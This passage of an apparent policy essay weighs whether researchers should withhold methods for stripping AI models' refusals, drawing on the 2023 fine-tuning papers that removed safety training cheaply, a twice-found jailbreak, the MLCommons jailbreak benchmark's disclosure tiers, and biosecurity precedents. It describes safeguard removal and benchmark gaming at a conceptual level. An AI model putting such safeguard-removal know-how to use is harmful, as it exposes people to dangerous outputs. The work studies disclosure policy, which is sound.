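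The same study suggests why supporting software can change results so much. When Galea Curmi and Wilde gave models more detailed instructions and a map of how the program's parts connect, a score that weights flaws by severity rose by 86% for the smallest of four models and by 2% for the strongest. Better tools may therefore let people find a hidden method that they lack the skill to find on their own.

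### From software flaws to safeguards

Software studies may understate the danger because an attempt counts as a success only if it finds one particular flaw. Someone who wants a model without refusals can use any method that works, not just the one an author withheld.

Someone removing a model's safeguards also gets better feedback than the models in David and Gervais's experiment, many of which failed because they couldn't distinguish the intended flaw from a plausible alternative. A person altering a model can ask it harmful questions and quickly see whether it still refuses, though this doesn't show whether the answers are useful.

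In other respects a withheld method for removing safeguards may be harder to find. A scanner can read a file for a few cents, while someone altering a model may have to train it and test the result many times. That is closer to the work in RECLAIM, where agents often stopped early or failed to check what they had built. The attacker also has no faulty file to inspect. A paper gives readers a similar head start if it names the general class of method, but not if it reports only that a safeguard was broken.

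Research on the behaviour of language models is probably a closer match to safeguard removal than research on software flaws is. *FIRE-Bench* (February 2026) gives agents 30 tasks in which they have to re-establish published findings about that behaviour. The best agents scored below 50 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong findings, and their results varied a lot between runs. Newer agents may do better. The benchmark tests whether agents reach correct conclusions, not whether they can produce a working method, and an agent could be good at one and bad at the other.

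These percentages show how often a model succeeds when someone gives it the task and a strong hint. The rate of rediscovery outside the laboratory also depends on how many people are looking, what they already know, and whether they give up, so none of these percentages can serve as that rate in the illustrative formula for withholding.

The general patterns are more likely to hold in other cases. A withheld method is less likely to stay secret when many groups search for it with different tools, and one model's failure to rebuild it is weak evidence that another would fail. An author who tests whether an agent can rebuild a withheld method should run several models, each several times, before concluding that the method will stay secret.

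### An experiment that would test it directly

A direct test would use a set of methods for removing safeguards and vary only how much of each method people see. Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of five levels of detail: no paper, the bare finding, the general class of method, the full text, or the full text with code. Every method would appear at every level with different participants, so hard methods wouldn't be concentrated at one level as expensive papers were in RECLAIM. The group without a paper could use anything already public. Comparing the other groups with it would measure the uplift from each level of detail.

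The methods would have to be new, because participants could look up published ones and AI models may have learned them in training. Most of the work could use a harmless stand-in for real safeguards, such as training a model to refuse questions about cooking. Such a safeguard might be easier to remove than one a company has refined for years, so a smaller part of the experiment would need to test real safeguards in a secure laboratory. The researchers would publish success rates and times but not the methods.

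The experiments should include two kinds of participant, since the policy question is whether a given detail helps misusers more than it helps science. Competent programmers without research experience would stand in for misusers, with AI agents to help them. The experimenters would measure how long the programmers took to produce a model that no longer refused requests but could still give useful answers.

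Experienced researchers would act as the replicators, and some of the papers they received would contain false results. Their score would be how often they correctly judged whether a paper's claim was true. If the full text let replicators catch most of the false claims while programmers still needed months without the code, the case for publishing the text alone would be strong. If the programmers needed only days, keeping the code private would achieve little.

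The experiment is small enough to run with agents. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 41% and 15% requires about 46 attempts at each level, or 230 in all. At RECLAIM's average of $12 per run, that would cost about $2,800. Attempts on the same method tend to succeed or fail together, so the experiment would need more than 230 attempts.

Using human participants would require far more labor. If each of the 230 attempts took 40 hours, the programmers alone would need 9,200 hours. A smaller version could test people only on the full text, with and without code, which would take 92 attempts and about 3,700 hours.

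The times would also help estimate how long a method would stay secret, if researchers account for the number of people searching. If one team has an even chance of finding a method within a year, then 20 such teams searching independently at a constant rate have an even chance that at least one finds it within about 18 days. Real searchers are less independent. When Kim and colleagues gave one model five attempts at each task, it solved 48% of the tasks, up from 35% with one attempt, whereas independent attempts would have solved 89%. The experiment should therefore record which methods no participant recovers and which only some do.

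Conferences could help with these experiments, because some already ask authors to show withheld material to reviewers in confidence. With the authors' consent, an organiser could send a few new methods to a secure laboratory before publication and use the results when deciding what future papers may leave out.

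## Records of independent rediscovery

Laboratory tests can show that people or AI models are able to recover a withheld method, but only records of real discoveries show how soon they do. For safeguard removal, the best record comes from late 2023, when several teams reported within weeks of one another that further training could remove a model's refusals. In the much larger records from computer security, the share of flaws that a second party finds ranges from about 6% in a year to more than a fifth.

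### Six papers in 36 days

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, then the most capable open-weight model. In August OpenAI began letting customers train GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of its hosted models, on their own data. Both releases raised the question of whether a model's refusals would survive further training.

On 4 October 2023, Yang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Shadow Alignment* that they had removed the refusals of eight open-weight models from five organisations. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) followed a day later and covered GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model. Qi's team also found that customers could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while training it for harmless purposes. Qi later led the retests of two supposedly durable safeguards.

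Three more papers followed that month. *Language Model Unalignment* (Bhardwaj and Poria, 2023) proposed safeguard removal as a way to test how deep a model's safety training goes. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 model, and *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) did the same with a smaller one. In November, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to OpenAI's best model. The teams reported costs ranging from under 20 cents to under $245.

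| Paper | Submitted in 2023 | Treatment of the other papers | What the authors released or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 4 October | Cites none of them | Mention no withholding |
| Qi and colleagues | 5 October | Cites none of them | Withheld harmful data and raw outputs, promised the code, offered test questions to verified researchers |
| Bhardwaj and Poria | 22 October | Compares its approach with jailbreaks | Printed a sample of their training data |
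| Lermen and colleagues | 31 October | Cites Yang's and Qi's papers as related work | Withheld weights, data and exact methods, offered test questions on request |
| Gade and colleagues | 31 October | Cites Yang's and Qi's papers as recent work | Withheld weights, data and method |
| Zhan and colleagues | 9 November | Calls Yang's and Qi's papers concurrent | Mention no withholding, told OpenAI |

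### How many separate finds?

The six papers represent fewer than six independent discoveries. Three of the four people who wrote *BadLlama* also wrote the paper on the largest Llama 2 model, and both projects came out of the same training program for safety researchers in the summer of 2023. Neither paper cites the other, so anyone counting rediscoveries from citations alone would wrongly treat them as independent.

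That leaves five teams, and the first three almost certainly worked independently. Qi's paper appeared a day after Yang's, which was too soon for anyone to have run its experiments and written them up in response. The team behind the two 31 October papers had already described its results in two forum posts on 12 October: *unRLHF* (Gade, Ladish and Lermen, 2023) and *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, an early version of the paper by Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish. When a reader pointed to Yang's paper, a member of the team replied that the two groups had worked "in parallel without knowing of the other".

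Bhardwaj and Poria probably also made the discovery independently. They write that they succeeded within days of OpenAI opening its model to further training, which would put their result well before the first paper. But this is their own account, and they give no date for the experiment.

The evidence of independence is weakest for Zhan and colleagues. They call the earlier papers concurrent, but they submitted theirs five weeks after Yang's and describe their research question as one the earlier results raised. They may have started before reading those papers, but nothing in their paper shows that they did. The record therefore contains three firm cases of independent rediscovery, one probable case and one possible case.

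### What an embargo would have achieved

If Yang's team had kept its paper private for 90 days, as is common with software flaws, the embargo would have ended on 2 January 2024. All five of the other papers came out before then, and the first would have ended the secrecy after one day.

An embargo might still have protected details that differ between the papers, but a misuser could have used any of the other versions instead of Yang's. Authors who ask whether someone will rediscover their method should therefore count every method with the same effect, even those they consider scientifically different.

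The two 31 October papers came from one team, which withheld its data and exact methods so that misusers could not easily repeat the work. The forum post argues that the basic concept, cost and results were enough to convince readers, but concedes that publishing even those might inspire imitators. By then, Yang's much fuller description had been public for eight days, so withholding could protect only what was specific to this team's work, chiefly how to remove safeguards from the largest model cheaply.

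Yang's team deliberately made the opposite choice. In its ethics statement, the team admits a "notable risk of potential misuse" but argues that without open discussion, malicious people might use the technique in secret. Whatever the merits of that argument, the team's choice overrode other groups' caution, because the public can learn whatever the most open group publishes. With this problem in mind, Shevlane and Dafoe urged researchers to choose a rule for the whole field.

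Some readers thought even the restricted version gave away too much. One commenter on the forum post objected to publicising a safety problem without a solution and said the posts contained too much detail. One author replied that somebody had to show that current safety training fails against this kind of change before anyone would work on something better. Yang's paper had come out more than a week before this exchange, so the restraint the commenter wanted could no longer keep the finding private.

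The coincidence did have a scientific benefit, because it partly replaced replication. Three teams altered the same 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2:

- Yang's altered model gave harmful answers to 99.5% of 200 test questions.
- Bhardwaj and Poria's did so for 93% of 700.
- Gade's refused only about 2% of 520.

The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the questions and scoring rules differ. Gade's team also scored this test by searching for stock refusal phrases, which often exaggerates success. Even so, three separate teams saw nearly all the refusals disappear, so readers of *BadLlama* could reasonably believe its main result even though it withheld everything needed to repeat the procedure. When others can rediscover a method quickly, withholding it gives little protection, but it also hinders replication less than the missing details would suggest.

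### A jailbreak that two people found

In a more recent case, a safety researcher noticed on 9 September 2025 that part of a tool built for another project would also work as a jailbreak. The researcher made it reliable on one model in two or three hours and, after about three days of testing, found that it worked on three of the four leading models tried. Someone who publishes jailbreaks under the name Pliny separately developed one based on a similar idea.

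The researcher told developers about the problem, withheld the wording and published a general account. The researcher later read the literature and found that others had already documented every component, though not the combination.

This is weaker evidence of rediscovery than the 2023 papers. The two jailbreaks use the same approach with different text, both people could have drawn on the same published components, and the claim of independence rests on one person's account. Still, many withheld methods are probably like this one. If a method combines familiar parts, anyone who knows those parts could rediscover it, and its author can estimate how many people know them. Fewer people should be able to rediscover a method that depends on a new scientific insight.

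### GPT-2 and its copies

The best-known attempt to withhold AI research involved a whole language model, GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019, publishing a paper and releasing a small version with 124 million parameters. The company held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion, along with the training data and training code, because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

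Outsiders replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished its staged release. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a full-size copy and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. His copy was considerably weaker than the original. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train. They adapted the published code of Grover, the fake-news model that Shevlane and Dafoe discuss.

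A comparable model became public after 189 days. For the last 75 days of the staged release, anyone could download a rough equivalent of the model OpenAI was withholding.

The six months are weak evidence of how long a method for removing safeguards would stay secret. OpenAI had described GPT-2's design in its paper, so other groups mainly needed data, computing power and time. None of the 2023 teams reported spending more than $245, and far more people can afford that than $50,000. GPT-2 also shows that withholding a model can delay some people more than others. A well-funded laboratory could have built a copy quickly, while a spammer with no technical skill had to wait for someone else to release one.

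OpenAI used the delay to study possible misuse with outside partners and to work on detecting the model's text. In their 2019 report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues described a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. By then, they had found no strong evidence of misuse.

It is hard to know how much of that to credit to the staged release. The Brown graduates' copy was public for 75 days without any widely reported wave of misuse, which suggests that the model was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. Scientists who were not among OpenAI's partners could not test the full model for almost nine months. The clearest achievement may be Leahy's decision to hold back his copy, which shows that a developer could persuade a stranger to do so. But persuasion works only on people the developer knows about, and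 one person who refuses can make the model public.

### Two rates for software flaws

Computer security has enough recorded cases of rediscovery to calculate rates. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Of these flaws, 12.7% had been found by more than one party; for Android alone, the share was 21.9%. Over 60% of the rediscoveries in Android and Chrome came within a month of the first report.

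The RAND Corporation published a much lower figure the same year in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 flaws whose finders had written working attacks and kept them private. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of such a collection in a typical year, and the flaws stayed undisclosed for 6.9 years on average. That yearly rate is close to the slow case in the earlier illustration of how long secrecy protects.

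| | Herr, Schneier and Morris | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | More than 4,300 that finders had reported to developers | More than 200 that finders had kept private |
| What counts as rediscovery | Another party reports the same flaw | An outsider discloses the flaw publicly |
| Result | 12.7% of all flaws, 21.9% for Android | About 5.7% a year |

The two studies sampled different kinds of flaws. Herr's team counted flaws in popular products that many people were searching, often for a reward. Such a sample contains many flaws that are easy to find. RAND's sample came from people who wanted working attacks that would stay secret for years, so they had good reason to choose flaws that others would struggle to find.

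The definitions of rediscovery also differ. A second finder only has to report the flaw to be counted in a developer's records, but has to make it public to be counted in RAND's data. If two governments found the same flaw and both kept quiet, RAND's method would record no rediscovery, so its 5.7% probably underestimates how often someone else finds a private flaw. Herr's figures also miss silent finders, because attackers don't report flaws to developers.

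RAND's figure is also a yearly rate, while 12.7% is a share of all the flaws in the sample, most of which developers presumably fixed well within a year. A second report can count as an independent find only until the flaw is fixed, so some flaws that others would eventually have found are never recorded as rediscoveries.

If 60% of Android's rediscoveries came within a month, second finders reported about 13% of all the Android flaws in that time. At RAND's rate, outsiders would disclose only about 0.5% of a private collection in a month. By this rough calculation, the monthly rates differ more than twentyfold, although the original percentages seem fairly close because both look like yearly rates.

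The Android figures also suggest that the rate of rediscovery falls over time. Among flaws that nobody else reported in the first month, only about 10% were ever reported a second time. Other people find the easy flaws quickly, so the ones that remain are harder to find. The illustrative formula assumes a constant rate, so it would overstate the risk of rediscovery for a secret that has already lasted a while. An author who hears of no rediscovery in the first month has some reason to expect the secret to last longer, provided that other finders would have reported it.

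Safeguard removal on open-weight models resembles RAND's sample in that no fix limits the time others have to find a method, and people who misuse one have reason to keep it secret. As in Herr's sample, many people are studying the same popular targets. The 2023 papers look more like Herr's easy flaws, but a method that defeats a safeguard built to resist further training could be closer to RAND's.

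### Duplicate reports in 2026

All the figures so far come from before AI tools became good at finding flaws. In 2026, maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began to receive duplicate reports within days of one another. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, wrote that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to several a day, and that most were now correct. Duplicates, which had hardly ever appeared on the list, now arrived daily.

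Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, blamed duplicate reports on people finding "the same things with the same tools". According to a rough estimate that has circulated, 30% of reports were duplicates.

That 30% is a share of reports, while Herr's 12.7% is a share of flaws, so the two can't be compared directly. Suppose 30 of 100 reports repeat an earlier one, leaving 70 different flaws. If each repeat concerns a different flaw, 30 of the 70 flaws, or 43%, had more than one finder. If all 30 repeats concern the same few flaws, the share is far lower.

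If 12.7% of flaws each drew one extra report, duplicates would make up about 11% of all reports. An increase from 11% to 30% would be large, but Herr's sample did not include the kernel, and 30% is only an estimate. The maintainers' observation that duplicates on the same list went from rare to daily is better evidence of a change, even without an exact number.

Torvalds concluded that flaws found with AI tools are effectively not secret. He argued that discussing them on a private list wastes maintainers' time and makes duplication worse, because people can't see what others have already reported.

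Attackers who could find a flaw may not have found it. They still need to search the right code, recognise which result matters and build a working attack, whereas publication reveals the flaw to everyone at once, including people who would never have looked. In controlled tests, even the best model missed about a third of the known flaws, so an embargo may still protect flaws that common tools miss.

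Besides keeping a flaw secret, an embargo gives companies that distribute Linux time to prepare and test an update. Users are safer if the fix is ready when the news comes out. Fast rediscovery is a reason to shorten the embargo, but some embargo is still needed. Torvalds's argument is strongest for minor flaws that any tool will find, because handling them privately takes maintainers a lot of work and protects almost nothing.

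Much the same reasoning applies to hosted AI models. For open-weight models, the argument that a delay gives developers time to prepare updates mostly doesn't apply. The remaining argument is that publication gives everybody a method that only some people could otherwise find. That can still justify a delay, but only while few people have found it.

### Why the records mislead

These records leave out people who found a weakness and did not publish it. The 2023 cluster is a rare case in which some of them came forward. In the comments on the forum post, at least two readers wrote that they had already discovered the same weakness. One belonged to a team that planned to take its results privately to politicians and ask for legislation. The other had decided not to publish for lack of a solution. Nobody can check these accounts, but if they are true, at least two readers of a single web page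 had found the weakness without publishing it, compared with five teams that published. Criminals and intelligence agencies have stronger reasons to stay silent than these readers did.

Unreported cases make rediscovery look rarer than it is, but the choice of cases makes it look more common. People remember the 2023 papers because so many appeared together. Counting the two forum posts as one release, the five teams' results became public at intervals of 1, 7, 10 and 18 days, or nine days on average. This average can't be assumed to hold for other methods, because a method that only one team ever found would not have attracted attention as a case of rediscovery. Calculating a rate of rediscovery would require a list of all the methods in some category, including those found by only one team, and nobody seems to have compiled such a list for safeguard removal.

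Hints cause a different problem because they can spread without being cited. A co-author of the forum post wrote that a public remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, had partly inspired the work. Researchers also talk at conferences and read one another's drafts. Two teams can honestly describe their work as independent even if both heard the same suggestion a few months earlier.

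Whether to count a rediscovery that was helped by hints depends on the purpose of the record. A historian studying whether two people had the same idea unaided should leave it out, but an author deciding whether to withhold a method should usually include it, because other people will hear hints about that method too, especially if the author announces that it exists.

The 2023 teams also had a lot in common, even where they gave each other no hints. They were reacting to the same new models and the same training service. Five of the six papers report testing their altered models at least partly on the same published collection of harmful requests. Once the models, training service and requests were available, the experiment was obvious, and several groups ran it at about the same time.

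Shared tools have the same effect on software flaws, so an average rate of rediscovery can be too low for some flaws and too high for others. Imagine 50 people who all use the same AI model to search a program. Most of them may report a given flaw within days if the model can find it, but if it can't, all 50 may miss the flaw until a better model comes out. The 50 people are then closer to one searcher than to 50, and the date of the next model release may matter more than the number of people looking. An author who found a method with a widely available tool should expect others to find it soon.

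The last difficulty is deciding what counts as the same discovery. The forum post mentions that other developers had already released versions of Llama 2 that answered harmful requests. Most had started from the version that Meta released without safety training, so they had no refusals to remove. Their method was different, but the result was similar. When Gade and colleagues tested a popular model of this kind, it refused 13% of harmful requests, compared with 2% for their own. A record limited to methods would not count this as rediscovery, even though someone who just wanted a model without refusals could already get one.

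Better records would not be difficult to start. Journals and conferences could ask authors when they first got a method to work, which tools they used and what they had heard about similar work. Researchers who decide not to publish could deposit a dated cryptographic commitment. If someone else later published the method, the researchers could open the commitment to show that they had found it earlier. People who misuse such methods would not take part, but the records would at least make it possible to count those who withhold a discovery for good reasons.

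## Case reports of methods shared only with approved researchers

When others are unlikely to find a method soon, its authors can share it only with approved researchers, but few have tried this. The main AI case is the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark of October 2026, and the most complete scheme covers a biology paper from 2025. Nobody outside either project seems to have published a replication that used the restricted material.

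Two older biology cases show problems with such secrecy. In one, governments and journals wanted restricted sharing but had nobody to run it. In the other, a laboratory kept a gene sequence secret because of a danger that looked much smaller once outsiders tested it.

### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

MLCommons is an industry consortium that builds tests for AI systems. Its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 measures how much more often a model gives unsafe answers when a known jailbreak disguises the request. Maple and colleagues gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then disguised. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

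MLCommons took its jailbreaks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, then tried several versions of each on three models and kept the ones that worked best. Someone planning misuse could find most of these jailbreaks in public, but the finished selection would save them a lot of trial and error.

| Material | Public | For authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
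| Results | Each model's overall grade; results by hazard and by type of attack, averaged over all models | Each model's results by hazard and by type of attack |
| Attacks | The broad categories | The specific attacks, their prompts and code, and which attack went with which request |
| Scoring | The rubric, the rules for a violation and the measured error rates | The scorer's component models, prompts and thresholds |
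| Records | None | Prompts, responses, human labels and scores |

MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible because nobody can take back a published result. It judged each hazard category by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. The criteria were how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether it could be reversed, whether the content has lawful uses, whether attackers lack information or materials, and how sophisticated the likely attackers are. Whether attackers lack information matters most for uplift, because a description does little to help someone who already knows what to do but can't get the materials.

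Indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation received the closest scrutiny, with different outcomes. For weapons, the worst harm is catastrophic, and the need for specialised knowledge is a large part of what stops people from causing it. MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average over all the models. A ranking could show misusers which model helps most readily, and that model's developer couldn't fix copies already downloaded.

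MLCommons expects to publish more about child sexual exploitation, although it is the one category whose content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to this abuse. That seems reasonable, because a score gives an offender no content and the people who asked for it have a specific use for it.

For now, MLCommons withholds each model's results in every category because of concerns about accuracy, even in categories where the danger is much smaller, such as defamation and intellectual property. A member organisation proposed publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error, and version 1.0 can't provide adequate ones. The automated scorer makes more mistakes than the consortium's target allows, and each category has only 24 underlying requests. Even with a perfect scorer, a rate of 50% measured on 24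 independent requests would have a margin of about 20 percentage points either way. Testing many disguised versions of the same 24 requests narrows that margin only partly.

### Who has checked the benchmark

MLCommons offers the withheld records to "authorized auditors and researchers under controlled conditions". Its disclosure policy doesn't explain how to apply, which researchers qualify or what rejected applicants can do. Maple and colleagues report only one inspection, in which an unnamed member organisation reviewed the attack implementations.

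That review is useful, but members help to build the benchmark, so it is closer to an internal check than to replication. It also covered the attacks but not the scoring, the source of much of the known error. MLCommons did show preliminary results and its disclosure plan to outside experts before publication, but commenting on a plan takes much less work than rerunning a test.

A mistake that MLCommons itself found shows how little outsiders can check. A small model from the Qwen family had helped generate one of the jailbreaks, so the benchmark's rules should have barred that model from the test. MLCommons noticed this after running the test, kept both the model and the attack, and then worked out how much the overlap could matter.

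Let R be the model's rate of unsafe responses over all 11 attacks. Suppose the tainted attack succeeded every time, which is the worst case. The other ten would then average (11R − 1)/10, which is lower than R by

R − (11R − 1)/10 = (1 − R)/10.

If R were 30%, removing the attack could lower the rate by at most 7 percentage points. Maple and colleagues write that a change within this bound would leave the model's grade the same. Anybody can check the algebra, but calculating the actual change requires the withheld records. MLCommons could have published the corrected rate without revealing anything about the attack.

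The bound also omits a possible bias in how the attack versions were chosen. MLCommons compared versions of every attack on three models, including the same Qwen model, so the whole set may work unusually well against that model. An approved outsider could estimate this bias by choosing the versions again without it.

### Keeping the test from developers

Another reason for MLCommons's secrecy is that developers who know the questions in a test can train for it, which would be a problem even if no one ever misused a jailbreak. A model could learn to recognise the disguises used in the benchmark while remaining just as vulnerable to others, and a developer with a copy of the scorer could train a model to produce harmful answers that the scorer misses. In either case the score would improve without the model becoming safer. Maple and colleagues cite the BenchRisk assessment, which found that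 most public benchmarks have almost no protection against this.

In version 1.0, three of the larger models gave unsafe answers less often under attack than when asked plainly, an odd result that fits this worry. They may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. But they may also have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the scorer may have made errors. There isn't enough detail in the public figures to distinguish these explanations.

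MLCommons took the attacks largely from public sources, so hiding its selection probably protects the test more than it protects the public. It may also improve safety a little, because a developer who doesn't know which dozen attacks were chosen has to defend against all published attacks.

The secrecy is incomplete because the 264 requests come from a public practice set of about 12,000, so a developer can train on the undisguised versions. MLCommons plans to switch to a private set. MLCommons left out closed models partly because running open-weight models lets it control who keeps the prompts. Later versions will include hosted systems, and MLCommons will then have to send test prompts to the companies it is grading or agree with them on how long they keep the records.

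JailbreakBench requires contributors to publish their prompts, which lets developers train on them. Prompts used for training are poor tests afterwards, so the field needs some public prompts and some private ones. Maple and colleagues mention two other approaches, replacing the prompts regularly and controlling access to numbered versions of a dataset. MLCommons could also publish old prompts whenever it replaces them, which would end the risk of developers training on prompts still used for testing. People could still misuse the published prompts, because old attacks still work on old open-weight models.

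MLCommons couldn't always reproduce the success rates in the papers that introduced the attacks. It gives plausible reasons, including looser definitions of success in the original papers and newer models that resist old attacks. Other scientists would want to know which papers' results failed to replicate, but they can't tell because the list of attacks is private.

### The protein-screening paper

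Companies that make DNA to order check their customers' requests against lists of dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports evidence from computer studies that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the checks missed them. Publishing all the data and code would have let others confirm the result, but might also have helped somebody get past the checks.

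The project began in late 2023, when Microsoft researchers were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* compares what they found to a zero-day flaw in software. The researchers told a small group of workshop participants, then worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to test the screening software and write patches for it. The team published on 2 October 2025, once the patches were widely in use.

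The whole project stayed confidential for about two years, far longer than the 90 days common for software flaws. Keeping it secret that long would have made little sense for a method with a half-life of one month, but this flaw took unusual expertise to find, and the companies that had to install the fix wanted it.

To decide what to release, the researchers consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything made public so that others could repeat the work, while some wanted much less released. The researchers therefore divided the data and code into several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most hazardous software.

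A researcher who wants restricted material applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, and states their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves it, the researcher signs an agreement suited to the material, which includes a promise not to disclose it, and then receives the data. The agreement has to allow researchers to report a failed replication, because otherwise they could check the paper but not publish what they found.

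The rules also provide for releasing material once its risk has fallen, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. These arrangements improve on an author's informal offer to share details on request.

Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published how many researchers have applied, how many IBBIS has approved or how long decisions take. No outside replication through the scheme seems to have appeared either. Fourteen months is not long for a replication, but without a count of requests, outsiders cannot tell whether researchers are using the scheme.

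IBBIS is also not fully independent of the paper. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists twelve contributors, including one from IBBIS and others from DNA companies and makers of screening software. Including the people who had to fix the problem was sensible and probably sped up adoption. But it means an organisation with a co-author on the paper handles requests from people who want to check the paper. IBBIS could address this by naming its committee members and keeping the co-author out of these decisions.

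### What restricted sharing costs to run

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) includes interviews with organisations that restrict access to biological data or software, or are considering it. NTI is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. One case is an unnamed small international organisation whose description closely matches IBBIS and the protein-screening study. When NTI described it, the organisation was still working out the terms of its agreements. It had already spent staff time on the plan, and expected to spend more checking each applicant and to pay legal fees for user agreements and export controls.

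An academic team with a method for removing safeguards would face similar costs, usually without an endowment to cover them. The unnamed organisation wanted guidance on which risks justify which restrictions, faster ways to verify people, and template agreements. None of these has to be specific to biology, so a shared service could save each team from starting from scratch.

Large institutions have the staff to run a controlled-access system, but some researchers may not trust them. People at US national laboratories told NTI that they could run one. Another interviewee doubted that an American platform would suit material meant for users around the world. One interviewee also warned that scientists may avoid identifying themselves because they fear funding cuts or intimidation. A record of refusals would miss these scientists because they would never apply.

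Journals can also obstruct restricted sharing, because many require authors to make data and tools public. Several people NTI interviewed had negotiated with publishers over what to release. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for handling dangerous information.

The fix also needed organising. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that one flaw often affects many screening tools, partly because the tools depend on the same public databases. Warning only one maker would leave the others exposed, so a consortium founded in 2024 uses data-sharing agreements based on cybersecurity practice and is setting up a permanent working group. Methods for removing safeguards also tend to work on several developers' models, as they did in 2023, so those developers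 would need a similar arrangement.

The comparison is weaker after a fix is released. DNA companies could install the patches, which made the restricted data less dangerous, so IBBIS could reasonably consider releasing it. Developers can't patch the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a scheme for restricting a method that works on one would need some other condition for release, such as the model falling out of use.

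### The H5N1 papers: a plan with nobody to run it

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals print the general findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

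The US government said it would create a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need. The editor of *Science* made the journal's cooperation depend largely on a clear plan for doing so. The proposed arrangement was much like the restricted sharing that IBBIS later adopted, and many of the people whose agreement it needed were willing in principle.

No system existed for sharing the details only with approved researchers, and nobody could build one in a few weeks. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together flu experts, including the two lead researchers, to discuss the papers. They concluded that delaying full publication was better than quickly publishing parts of the papers. The practical obstacles included deciding who would hold the details and who would qualify to see them.

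Export controls made restricted sharing harder because they usually treat information that everyone can read more leniently than information that goes only to selected foreigners. NTI found the same difficulty with biological databases today. Restricting a paper can therefore create legal duties that open publication mostly avoids, although the Dutch government did require Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing.

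In March 2012 the advisory board reviewed revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. It changed its position partly because there was no system for sharing the methods only with approved researchers. The revisions also made the benefits and dangers clearer, including that ferrets which caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

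Months of argument delayed the papers without producing the protection that justified the delay. Flu researchers also paused such experiments in January 2012, initially for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. A conference that may receive a paper on a dangerous method for removing safeguards would do well to choose in advance who will hold the details. Once the paper arrives, authors, editors and officials will be negotiating under pressure, and other groups may be close to the same result.

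### Botulinum "type H": a danger that outsiders reassessed

In 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported on bacteria from an infant with botulism. They believed the bacteria made a new type of botulinum toxin, which they called type H. It would have been the first new type in about four decades. Their tests suggested that existing antitoxins did not work properly against it, so Barash and Arnon kept the toxin gene's sequence out of public databases until a treatment was available.

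The decision was easy to defend on those facts, because a poison without a treatment is about as strong a case for secrecy as there is in biology. But the case depended on one laboratory's measurements, which most other scientists could not check.

In late 2014, another team, at the US Food and Drug Administration, published a draft genome of the bacterium and described the toxin as a mosaic of types F and A. In 2015, a team at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, led by Susan Maslanka, reported that existing antitoxin against type A neutralised the toxin. The main reason for keeping the sequence secret, that no existing antitoxin worked, had therefore been wrong, and doctors had not known that a treatment existed.

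Publishing the sequence might not have quickly settled whether an antitoxin worked, because testing one requires actual toxin. It mattered more that other laboratories could work on the same strain. If authors withhold something because they believe no defence exists, they should share it first with researchers who can test that belief.

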